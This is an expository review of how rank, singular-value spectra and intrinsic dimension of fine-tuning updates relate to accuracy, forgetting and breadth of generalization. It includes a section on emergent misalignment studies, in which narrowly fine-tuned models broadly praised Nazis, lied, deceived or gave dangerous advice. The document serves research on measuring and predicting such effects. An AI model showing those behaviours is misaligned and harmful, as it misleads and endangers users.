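# Rank and spectra of fine-tuning updates as predictors of generalization

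## The update, its spectrum and the kinds of generalization at stake

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset. Developers use it to turn a language model into an assistant, teach it a programming language or change its style. The model stores most of what it has learned in its weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply the signals passing through each layer. Fine-tuning changes these numbers. If W₀ is one of these matrices before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the update is ΔW = W − W₀.

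Anyone evaluating a fine-tuned model can compute the update as soon as training ends, without writing test questions. The update to just one matrix of a mid-sized model contains about 17 million numbers, so researchers summarize it with a few quantities, chiefly its rank and singular values. They hope these quantities predict how the model will generalize, meaning how it will behave on inputs absent from its training data.

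### Singular values, worked by hand

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a nonnegative strength σ. It takes the part of the input along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For the update ΔW, the sum is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strengths in descending order. The strengths are called singular values, and their full list is the spectrum.

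A toy update has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying its transpose by the update gives a matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). This product scales the direction (1, 1) by 45 and the direction (1, −1) by 5. These factors are the squares of the update's singular values, so σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. The rank-one component for σ₁ has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the component for σ₂ has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two sum to the original update.

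The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here 45 + 5 = 50, which equals the sum of its squared entries (9 + 0 + 16 + 25). The strongest direction holds 45/50 of the energy, or 90%. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so this matrix has rank two, even though a rank-one matrix can reproduce 90% of its energy. Real updates show the same pattern on a larger scale. Unconstrained training leaves hardly any singular values at exactly zero, so researchers prefer graded measures that give weak directions less weight.

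The spectrum does not capture the directions in which an update acts. Swapping the two rows of the toy matrix changes its outputs but not its singular values. Reversing all its signs also preserves the singular values, although to a first approximation the update then pushes the model away from the trained behaviour. It is therefore impossible to deduce what a model has learned from singular values alone. If the spectrum predicts anything, it does so because training tends to produce certain shapes of update under certain conditions, which can only be established empirically. Because the spectrum omits directions, some measurements in this field compare the directions of the update with those of the original weights.

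### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models with seven billion weights, that means 16,777,216 trained numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has 4096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns. With r = 8, each contains 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the number in the full matrix. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update starts at zero. Its rank can never exceed r, because A maps every input to r numbers before B computes an output from them. For given A and B, the constant α multiplies all singular values by the same factor and doesn't change their shares of the energy, though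 it does affect training. After training, the developer can add the product to W₀, and the finished model runs exactly as fast as before. The full set of A and B matrices from one run is called an adapter.

The method rested on a conjecture that the change a model needs during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". Hu and colleagues tested it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by adapting two of the attention matrices in each layer. On WikiSQL, where the model turns English questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank r = 1 and 73.5% at r = 64. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% and 91.4% at the same ranks. They did not expect a small r to work for every task. In a footnote, they wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the task were in a different language from the one used for pretraining.

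### Three quantities that share the name rank

In this literature, "rank" can mean any of three quantities, none of which determines the others. One is the adapter rank r, which the developer chooses before training and which caps the rank of the update. Another is the rank the update has after training. Writers also often use the word loosely for the number of dimensions the task needs, the idea behind the formal notion of intrinsic dimension.

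An update's stable rank, its total energy divided by the energy of its strongest direction, can be far below the maximum rank r. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with r = 32 and measured a stable rank of 1.06 for some matrices, which means that one of the 32 available directions held about 94% of the energy. Adapters released by other developers had similarly low values.

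Without a ceiling on rank, the update spreads over many more directions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of the same model on Python code and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the update's energy. At the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks, and it grew with further training. They noted that a low-rank solution may well exist, but that full fine-tuning does not tend to find it.

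*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how few dimensions a task can need. It used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers, to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while training only 13 parameters in the entire model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined released models, including one trained for mathematics, in which reinforcement learning could change every weight, and found updates whose average rank exceeded 99% of the maximum. The two studies used different models and training recipes, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer from a nearly full-rank update that 13 dimensions would be enough.

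The dimension of a task is the number of degrees of freedom across the whole model, whereas rank describes a single matrix. Morris and colleagues train 13 numbers, but the resulting updates need not have rank 13, because the numbers multiply fixed random matrices and are reused in many places. Even one trained number multiplying a fixed matrix of rank 50 gives an update of rank 50. Conversely, LoRA at r = 1 trains 8,192 numbers for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, yet the update has rank at most 1.

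The number of directions that capture most of a full fine-tuning update is sometimes close to the rank LoRA needs. *Behemoth* (2026) describes edits to a small model whose matrices have a full rank of 256. After a single edit by full fine-tuning, fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change in a typical matrix. The rank LoRA needed depended on how much of the model the adapter covered. With r = 64, training one block of layers could override what the model had learned, while r = 32 generally required several blocks.

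### Accuracy, forgetting and breadth

"Generalization", like "rank", covers more than one thing here. Its ordinary meaning is accuracy on new examples of the trained task, such as programming problems that were not in the training set. The other two are forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, and breadth, which is the extent to which a trained behaviour appears on prompts unrelated to the training data.

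Biderman and colleagues measured accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic checks, and on GSM8K. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, LoRA with r = 256 scored 0.498 on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 0.497, yet the LoRA model kept more of its earlier ability. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained small text classifiers to equal accuracy with both methods and also found that LoRA models forgot less. When they varied α and the learning rate within LoRA, task accuracy hardly changed, but some LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones. A measurement that predicts accuracy therefore may not predict forgetting.

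### The insecure-code experiment

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) made breadth a safety concern. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a coding task and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Such broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training is called emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

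The main evidence for the argument is a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on security. Models trained on this educational version showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. Models trained on secure code didn't either, but that comparison is less closely matched, because the secure and insecure sets share less than 5% of their prompts, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Since the educational and insecure sets contain the same code, Betley and colleagues attributed the difference in misalignment to the intent that the request implies.

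This pair of runs is a demanding test for a forecaster who looks only at weights. The answers are the same in both runs but the breadth of generalization differs, so any property of the update that predicts breadth must also differ between them.

Later results for the educational control are less consistent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, mentioning class preparation and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% under the same treatment, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct,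 and could not recover the original ordering. There, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The contrast a predictor should reproduce therefore depends on the model and the prompts.

A fine-tuned model can also generalize broadly without forgetting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, one fifth of the total, contained poison. The trained model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, and gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

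### From an answer to a rate

The usual way to measure misalignment is to ask a model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sample many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. Incoherent answers are also left out of the total, so if 10 of 100 answers are incoherent and 18 of the other 90 score below 30 for alignment, the misalignment rate is 18/90, or 20%.

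That rate depends on the questions as much as on the model. Nadaf cites rates from the original experiment of 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the experimenters had fixed in advance. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the longer set as covering creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice. One paper may therefore report 20% and another 6% for the same model.

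The judge adds further variation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct scores, so a cutoff at 30 mostly counts how often it gave one particular score. This may explain why the threshold has so much influence.

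Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but peculiar material. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, and training on scatological themes did so 4.52% of the time. A rate of around 5% is therefore not enough to show that the training data was harmful. Some apparently broad generalization may also be forgetting, in which fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier safety training without creating a new disposition. The natural way to guard against both errors is a matched control, which repeats the same training run without the harmful feature.

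### What a decomposed benchmark adds

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and help with weapons of mass destruction. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items. It discards items from the same subject area as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice does not count as emergent. It also tests knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and flags models that lose more than five percentage points on these tests while becoming more misaligned. Twelve of its thirteen harmful datasets have a benign control built on the same prompts.

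For each behaviour, the benchmark reports the increase in its rate as a fraction of the largest increase possible, (new rate − old rate)/(1 − old rate). A model that deceived in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards scores 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of the thirteen datasets, producing 104 adapters. The rate on the original eight questions tracked the average size of the shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was much worse at predicting which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Among pairs of adapters with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Those runs would count as having no effect in a study that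 correlated a property of the update with this rate alone.

The benchmark used r = 32 for every adapter and one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so it cannot show how breadth changes with r or how much it varies between repeated runs. It does show that the rank ceiling alone does not determine the average shift, which ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though part of the latter may reflect lost capability.

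### The question for a forecaster

We need to know which measurement of the update predicts which outcome, and whether it adds anything to the training loss or the data. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers it trains on, is already computed during training, and a developer can read the dataset. If the spectrum merely changes with the length of training or the kind of data, it may correlate with forgetting or misalignment without giving the developer any new information. A fair test would first predict the outcome from the loss and data, then add the spectral measurement and check whether the prediction improves on runs that were not used for fitting. One reason for caution is that Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the effective rank of their updates, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, did not suffice to explain the differences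 in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The standard is lower for someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger, because they have the weights and perhaps a line of description but no loss curve or dataset. A measurement that only stands in for the missing data could still be useful to them, provided it works on adapters from training runs unlike those used to calibrate it.

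## Estimating how many dimensions a task needs

Developers can start forecasting generalization before they have an update to inspect, by estimating how many numbers training must adjust for their model to learn the task from their dataset. Researchers call the smallest number that suffices the task's intrinsic dimension. If it is small, a small adapter may be enough, and a theorem limits how much worse the trained model can do on new examples than on its training data.

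### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. A model has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten constraints, so the parameters can move in 990 independent directions from any solution and still satisfy them all. The intrinsic dimension is the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

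Nobody can count the constraints on a neural network by hand, so Li and colleagues measured them by experiment. They wrote the network's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting parameters, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. The experimenter freezes θ₀ and P and sets z to zero, so training begins from the original network. Each training step adjusts only z and recomputes all D parameters from the formula. Every parameter may change, but only within the d-dimensional slice that P defines. The experimenter records the final score and repeats the run with larger values of d until the score reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves. That value of d, often written d₉₀, is the estimate of the intrinsic dimension. On the toy problem, solutions first appeared at d = 10, as expected.

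The method works because a random slice with as many dimensions as there are constraints will almost certainly meet a flat set of solutions. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line almost always hits a given plane but misses a given line. The solutions of a real network form a curved set, which a slice of that size is not guaranteed to meet, and training can also fail to find a solution that the slice contains. The task may therefore need fewer dimensions than the method measures.

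Li and colleagues chose 90% because the dimension needed to match the full score varied too much. It could approach D when the ordinary network was very well tuned, and drop sharply when restricting training to a subspace happened to improve the score slightly.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 parameters reached the threshold at about d = 750, or 0.4% of its parameters. When Li and colleagues varied the network's width and depth across 20 versions, the parameter count changed by a factor of 24.1 but the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra parameters had mostly added redundancy. Two random seeds and 750 numbers are enough to rebuild the 750-dimensional network, so storing it takes 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793.

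### Pretrained language models

Li and colleagues trained their networks from random starting weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, instead used the weights of a pretrained language model as θ₀, so that d measured how many dimensions fine-tuning needs. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model with 355 million parameters, storing P for d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes. They therefore replaced P with the Fastfood transform, a fixed sequence of random sign flips, shuffles and scalings that does not require storing the matrix.

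They also introduced a structure-aware version of the measure, since different layers of a language model do different work. It gives each layer i a trained multiplier λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Training can then concentrate the change in the layers that matter for the task. The multipliers count towards d, so with 24 layers and d = 200, for example, z would have 176 numbers.

Aghajanyan and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For each model and dataset, they tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates for each value.

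| Model | MRPC, structure-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, structure-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The lowest figure, 207, is the source of the often-repeated claim that 200 parameters are enough to fine-tune RoBERTa. The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a model at the 90% threshold has made only about 78% of full fine-tuning's improvement over chance. Hu and colleagues report 90.9% accuracy for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC after full fine-tuning, which puts the threshold at 81.8%, and random guessing on a two-way choice scores 50%.

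The intrinsic dimension also fell throughout pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d₉₀ every 10,000 steps on six tasks. It fell on these tasks although pretraining never used them. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower values at every checkpoint than ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult inference problems.

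Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer dimensions, whereas size had made almost no difference to the MNIST networks. This is probably because larger models learn more reusable features during pretraining, which leaves less to learn in fine-tuning. The evidence for this trend is weaker, because the comparison used existing models from several families, which differ in training method as well as size. The trend also has exceptions, such as BERT-Large needing more dimensions than BERT-Base for MRPC when the layer multipliers were left out.

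Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension also had higher test accuracy and a smaller relative generalization gap, which Aghajanyan and colleagues defined as (training accuracy − test accuracy)/(1 − test accuracy). A model with 95% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a relative gap of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Longer pretraining could both lower the intrinsic dimension and improve generalization, so this correlation doesn't show that low dimension causes good generalization.

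### The square-root bound

A mathematical argument connects the two more directly. Suppose a computer stores each of the d trained numbers with b bits. Training can then produce at most 2^(bd) different models, because θ₀ and P do not change. For any one model chosen in advance and m independent training examples, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²). Training chooses its model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every possible model at once, and the probability of failure grows to at most 2^(bd) · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a tolerable risk δ and solving for ε gives

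ε = √[(bd ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

For fixed b and δ, the permitted gap grows roughly as √(d/m). The total number of parameters D does not appear, so a very large model gets the same guarantee as a small one if both learn the task in the same number of dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived this scaling from a related theorem on compressed models by Arora and colleagues (2018).

For MRPC, with d = 200 and m = 3,700, √(d/m) is about 0.23. Including the constants, with 16 bits per number and a 5% risk of failure, raises ε to 0.55, which guarantees nothing on a two-way choice, where guessing has an error of 0.5. Rounding each number to 4 bits would lower ε to 0.27, if the model still worked after rounding. QQP is harder and needs 774 dimensions, but its ε at 16 bits is only 0.11 because it has almost a hundred times as many examples.

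The bound applies to average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. It is an upper limit, so the actual gap may be far smaller. It also covers only models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues state this restriction and leave open whether ordinary training stays in such a small space.

A model with a better bound can perform worse. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), a study of GPT-style models, the model with the tightest bound combines LoRA with a random subspace. Its guaranteed loss is 12.12 bits per prediction, against 15.62 for random guessing, and its measured loss is 10.53. The unrestricted model has a much lower measured loss of 4.35, but its bound is 70.76, much worse than guessing.

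### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

Hu and colleagues cite both studies of intrinsic dimension as the inspiration for LoRA and its conjecture that fine-tuning updates have low rank, but the conjecture does not follow from the results of those studies.

Hu and colleagues supported the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs few dimensions by comparing GPT-3 adapters trained with r = 8 and r = 64. In the middle layer they examined, the strongest input direction of one adapter overlapped substantially with that of the other, while the weaker directions did not. They suggested that the weaker directions might contain mostly noise accumulated in training, which would explain why r = 1 had worked so well. The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. On WikiSQL, r = 8 on the query matrices alone gave 70.4% accuracy, while r = 4 on both the query and value matrices, with the same number of trained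 parameters, gave 73.7%.

The random-subspace method produces a high-rank update from a few trained numbers, because each column of P contains a random change to every weight matrix, and a random matrix almost always has full rank. *RandLoRA* (2025) deliberately uses this fact to get full-rank updates from few trained parameters.

Full fine-tuning does not restrict weight updates to a low-dimensional subspace. Each token in the training data contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, and thousands of these terms can sum to a full-rank change even if a few directions account for most of the improvement on the task.

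Theory has mostly addressed whether low-rank solutions exist, not whether training finds them. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier theorem by Jang and colleagues, which treats the model as linear around its starting weights. The theorem guarantees a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN, where N is the number of examples and K the number of outputs. For MRPC, with 3,700 examples and one output, this gives a rank of at most 85, well above the ranks that LoRA needs in practice.

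Nguyen-Chi and colleagues do not use the linear approximation. The training loss depends on the update only through its effect on the activations that reach the matrix, so two updates with the same effect on those activations fit the data equally well. If training also penalizes the sum of the update's singular values, a low-rank update among those that fit equally well can be optimal. Their general bound on the rank can be loose. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix whose training activations span all 4,096 input dimensions, the bound is 5,792, which exceeds the matrix's maximum possible rank of 4,096. They obtain tighter bounds for attention matrices. The argument requires the penalty on singular values. LoRA with weight decay applies an equivalent penalty, but ordinary full fine-tuning does not.

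In measurements of released models, full fine-tuning rarely produces a low-rank update. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it with their pretrained versions and found that nearly every weight matrix had changed at full rank or very close to it. *Structured Unrestricted-Rank Matrices for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports high-rank updates across vision and text tasks and notes that they can coexist with a low intrinsic dimension. Both papers count exact rank, which includes negligible directions, but Biderman and colleagues also found high counts when they included only enough directions to capture 90% of the energy. They suggest, as another reading of their result, that reconstructing the update takes more directions than performing the task.

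A developer who sets a LoRA adapter's rank r to match the rank of a full fine-tuning update can end up with too small an r. In the *Behemoth* experiments on editing a small model, restricting full fine-tuning to fewer blocks of layers lowered the rank of the update, in some cases by a factor of ten, but LoRA needed a higher r when it covered fewer blocks.

### Adapter capacity and dataset size

One can also ask how much information an adapter must store. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested adapter ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, choosing the best learning rate for each rank. On two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown began sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets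 the slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity.

According to figures that Thinking Machines cites, networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and language datasets usually carry about 1 bit of information per token, judged by the loss during the first pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter with r = 1 on all weight matrices has about 3 million parameters, so by this rough calculation it could store the information in roughly 6 million tokens. A dataset of 100 million tokens would need 50 million parameters, or r ≈ 17.

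This overestimates what most tasks require, because it counts the information needed to memorize the data, including details that do not help with new examples. The figure of 2 bits per parameter also comes from long training on synthetic facts. Thinking Machines says that how much capacity supervised learning needs is an open question, and that it cannot yet predict LoRA's performance accurately.

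Where the parameters are placed also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices alone with r = 256 did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone with r = 128, although each adapter had about 250 million parameters. Large training batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. An adapter can therefore do worse than full fine-tuning for reasons other than limited capacity.

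Biderman and colleagues viewed small adapters less favourably. They found that ranks from 16 to 64 tended to be too small for code and recommended r = 256. They also found that high ranks worked well only when α increased with r, so some published comparisons of ranks may show the effect of a poor choice of α. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its fine-tuning service, agrees with both studies that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeds its capacity.

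According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning needs much less capacity because the usual algorithms learn from a single reward at the end of each attempt, and that reward carries about one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. An adapter with r = 1 has almost ten times that many parameters, and it did as well as full fine-tuning in these experiments.

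### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues took the argument further with TinyLoRA, the method behind their 13-parameter model. For each weight matrix it computes

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions and values of the original matrix, and the Pᵢ are small fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ. Many matrices can share the same vᵢ, so the whole model may have very few trainable numbers. Keeping two singular directions worked best in the paper's tests, so in the main experiments the update to each matrix has rank at most two.

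The same 13 parameters were less effective with supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, supervised training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 83%, compared with 91% after reinforcement learning. With 120 parameters, the model scored 84% after supervised training and 95% after reinforcement learning. The number of dimensions a task needs therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

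For thirteen 16-bit numbers and 7,500 training problems, the square-root bound gives ε ≈ 0.10 at a 5% risk of failure, so test accuracy should be within about ten percentage points of training accuracy. The bound requires the pretrained weights to be independent of the training problems. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case the guarantee would not hold.

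Prior exposure might also explain some of the difference between model families. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, compared with 60% for a Llama model of similar size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning, which extends a trend Aghajanyan and colleagues found in much smaller models.

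Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Their second set of experiments, which used different training and evaluation settings, fits this explanation. The 7B model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from adapting to the way the test was run. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

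### Predicting accuracy from the number of parameters needed

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether intrinsic dimension predicts accuracy when the model and the problems stay the same. They wrote the solutions to GSM8K's training problems in 14 formats, including bare answers, short explanations, long explanations and computer programs. For each format, they trained LoRA adapters of many sizes and recorded the smallest number of parameters that reached a common training accuracy. These counts range from about one million into the billions. They are not comparable with the 207 for MRPC because even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has many parameters.

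Formats that needed fewer parameters led to better accuracy on GSM8K and five harder or altered versions of it. The rank correlation was 0.93 for Gemma-3 4B and 0.75 for Gemma-3 1B. Perplexity, which is lower when the pretrained model assigns higher probability to the tokens of the solutions, is a simpler predictor and came fairly close, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. The length of the solutions was a weak predictor.

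Errors in the data also increased the measure. When half of the short explanations led to wrong answers, the number of parameters the 4B model needed rose from 3.92 million to 2.73 billion, and its accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. Inconsistent solutions have no simple common pattern for the model to learn, so it needs more parameters to fit them.

The correlation is more useful for identifying poor formats than for ranking good ones. On the 4B model, the six most accurate formats needed between 1.49 and 2.55 million parameters, with several ties. Of these six, solutions in which the model simulated a program without running it were among those that needed the fewest parameters, but they were less accurate than the format that needed the most.

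Another difficulty is that measuring intrinsic dimension takes many training runs. Prasad and colleagues tried 20 adapter sizes for each format on the smaller model and 30 on the larger. A developer with enough compute for that many runs could instead train one large adapter for each format and test it on held-out problems. The study compares intrinsic dimension with length and two measures of how likely the solutions are under the pretrained model, but not with the accuracy the largest adapter reaches early in training, which the same runs already provide. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the sweep adds for someone who has begun training.

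### Choosing a rank before training

The gradient at the original weights is a much cheaper source of information. It gives the direction in which training would first move each matrix, and it is itself a matrix with singular values. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra, in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, choose the largest r for which

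σᵣ(G₀)² ≥ C/n

where G₀ is the gradient before training and C is a constant. If n is the number of training examples, the rule admits weaker directions as the dataset grows. Suppose the singular values of the gradient are 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.12, and C is 100. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 0.1, and only the first two squared values, 9 and 1, exceed it. With 10,000 examples the threshold falls to 0.01 and all four do, so the rule gives r = 4. The answer depends on C, which the developer has to set.

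The rule comes from an analysis of how LoRA's singular values grow. If the ideal update has singular values λᵢ, the learned update has singular values of approximately λᵢ tanh²(λᵢt/√2) after training time t. Strong directions grow first, so at t = 1 a direction with λ = 2 has reached 79% of its final strength, while one with λ = 0.5 has reached only 12%. The spectrum of an update therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Karuturi and colleagues report that their rule matched or outperformed AdaLoRA, a method that adjusts ranks during training, on text classification, chat and image recognition.

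Their analysis also implies that an unnecessarily high r does no harm, because the surplus singular values shrink to zero. Training runs do not always match this prediction. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment on the language model Phi3 in which raising r from 16 to 32 slightly lowered average accuracy on eight commonsense tests, from 81.8% to 80.3%.

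*LoRA-GA²* (2026) also examines gradients before training, but gives each layer its own rank according to how strongly the loss responds to that layer and how evenly the gradient's singular values are spread. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) calculates the smallest error possible at each rank and the error a constructed adapter can achieve. The calculation requires a full or high-rank update for the same task, so it can help compress a finished model but cannot make predictions before training. A review of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), still lists the relation between intrinsic dimension, dataset size and the best rank as unsolved.

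Unused rank in a trained adapter is an unsafe guide to how many dimensions a task needs. *LoRA-Lens*, a study of five models, found that training concentrated the energy of adapters in fewer directions, especially in the value matrices. Yet on three of the models, the loss was about 30 to 350 times as sensitive to the parameters of the value adapters as to those of the query adapters, so the matrices that seemed to have the most spare rank were the riskiest to reduce.

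### A threshold in stable rank

In the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping looked for the point at which added complexity begins to hurt accuracy. They trained RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large on three language-understanding tasks, raising r from 1 to the full width of the layer and choosing the best learning rate for each setting. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than r. Validation accuracy remained high while the stable rank of the full fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, stayed close to that of the original matrix, but accuracy declined once this stable rank passed a certain value.

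Awofeso and colleagues conclude that LoRA works well because training keeps it effectively low-rank, and that accuracy suffers when training doesn't. The size of the update could also explain the lower accuracy. Suppose the original matrix has a total energy of 100, of which 10 lies in its strongest direction, so its stable rank is 100/10 = 10. An update that adds 20 units of energy spread over other directions raises the stable rank to 12, while an equally spread update that adds 2 units raises it only to 10.2. A high stable rank in the fine-tuned matrix may therefore simply mean that training changed the weights too much.

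The threshold also differed between tasks and models. A developer needs validation scores from several runs on the task to find it, and can already tell from those scores which runs did well. The stable rank could still serve as a warning during later runs on the same model and task, but no universal threshold exists for checking a new adapter.

### Few dimensions, narrow or broad effects

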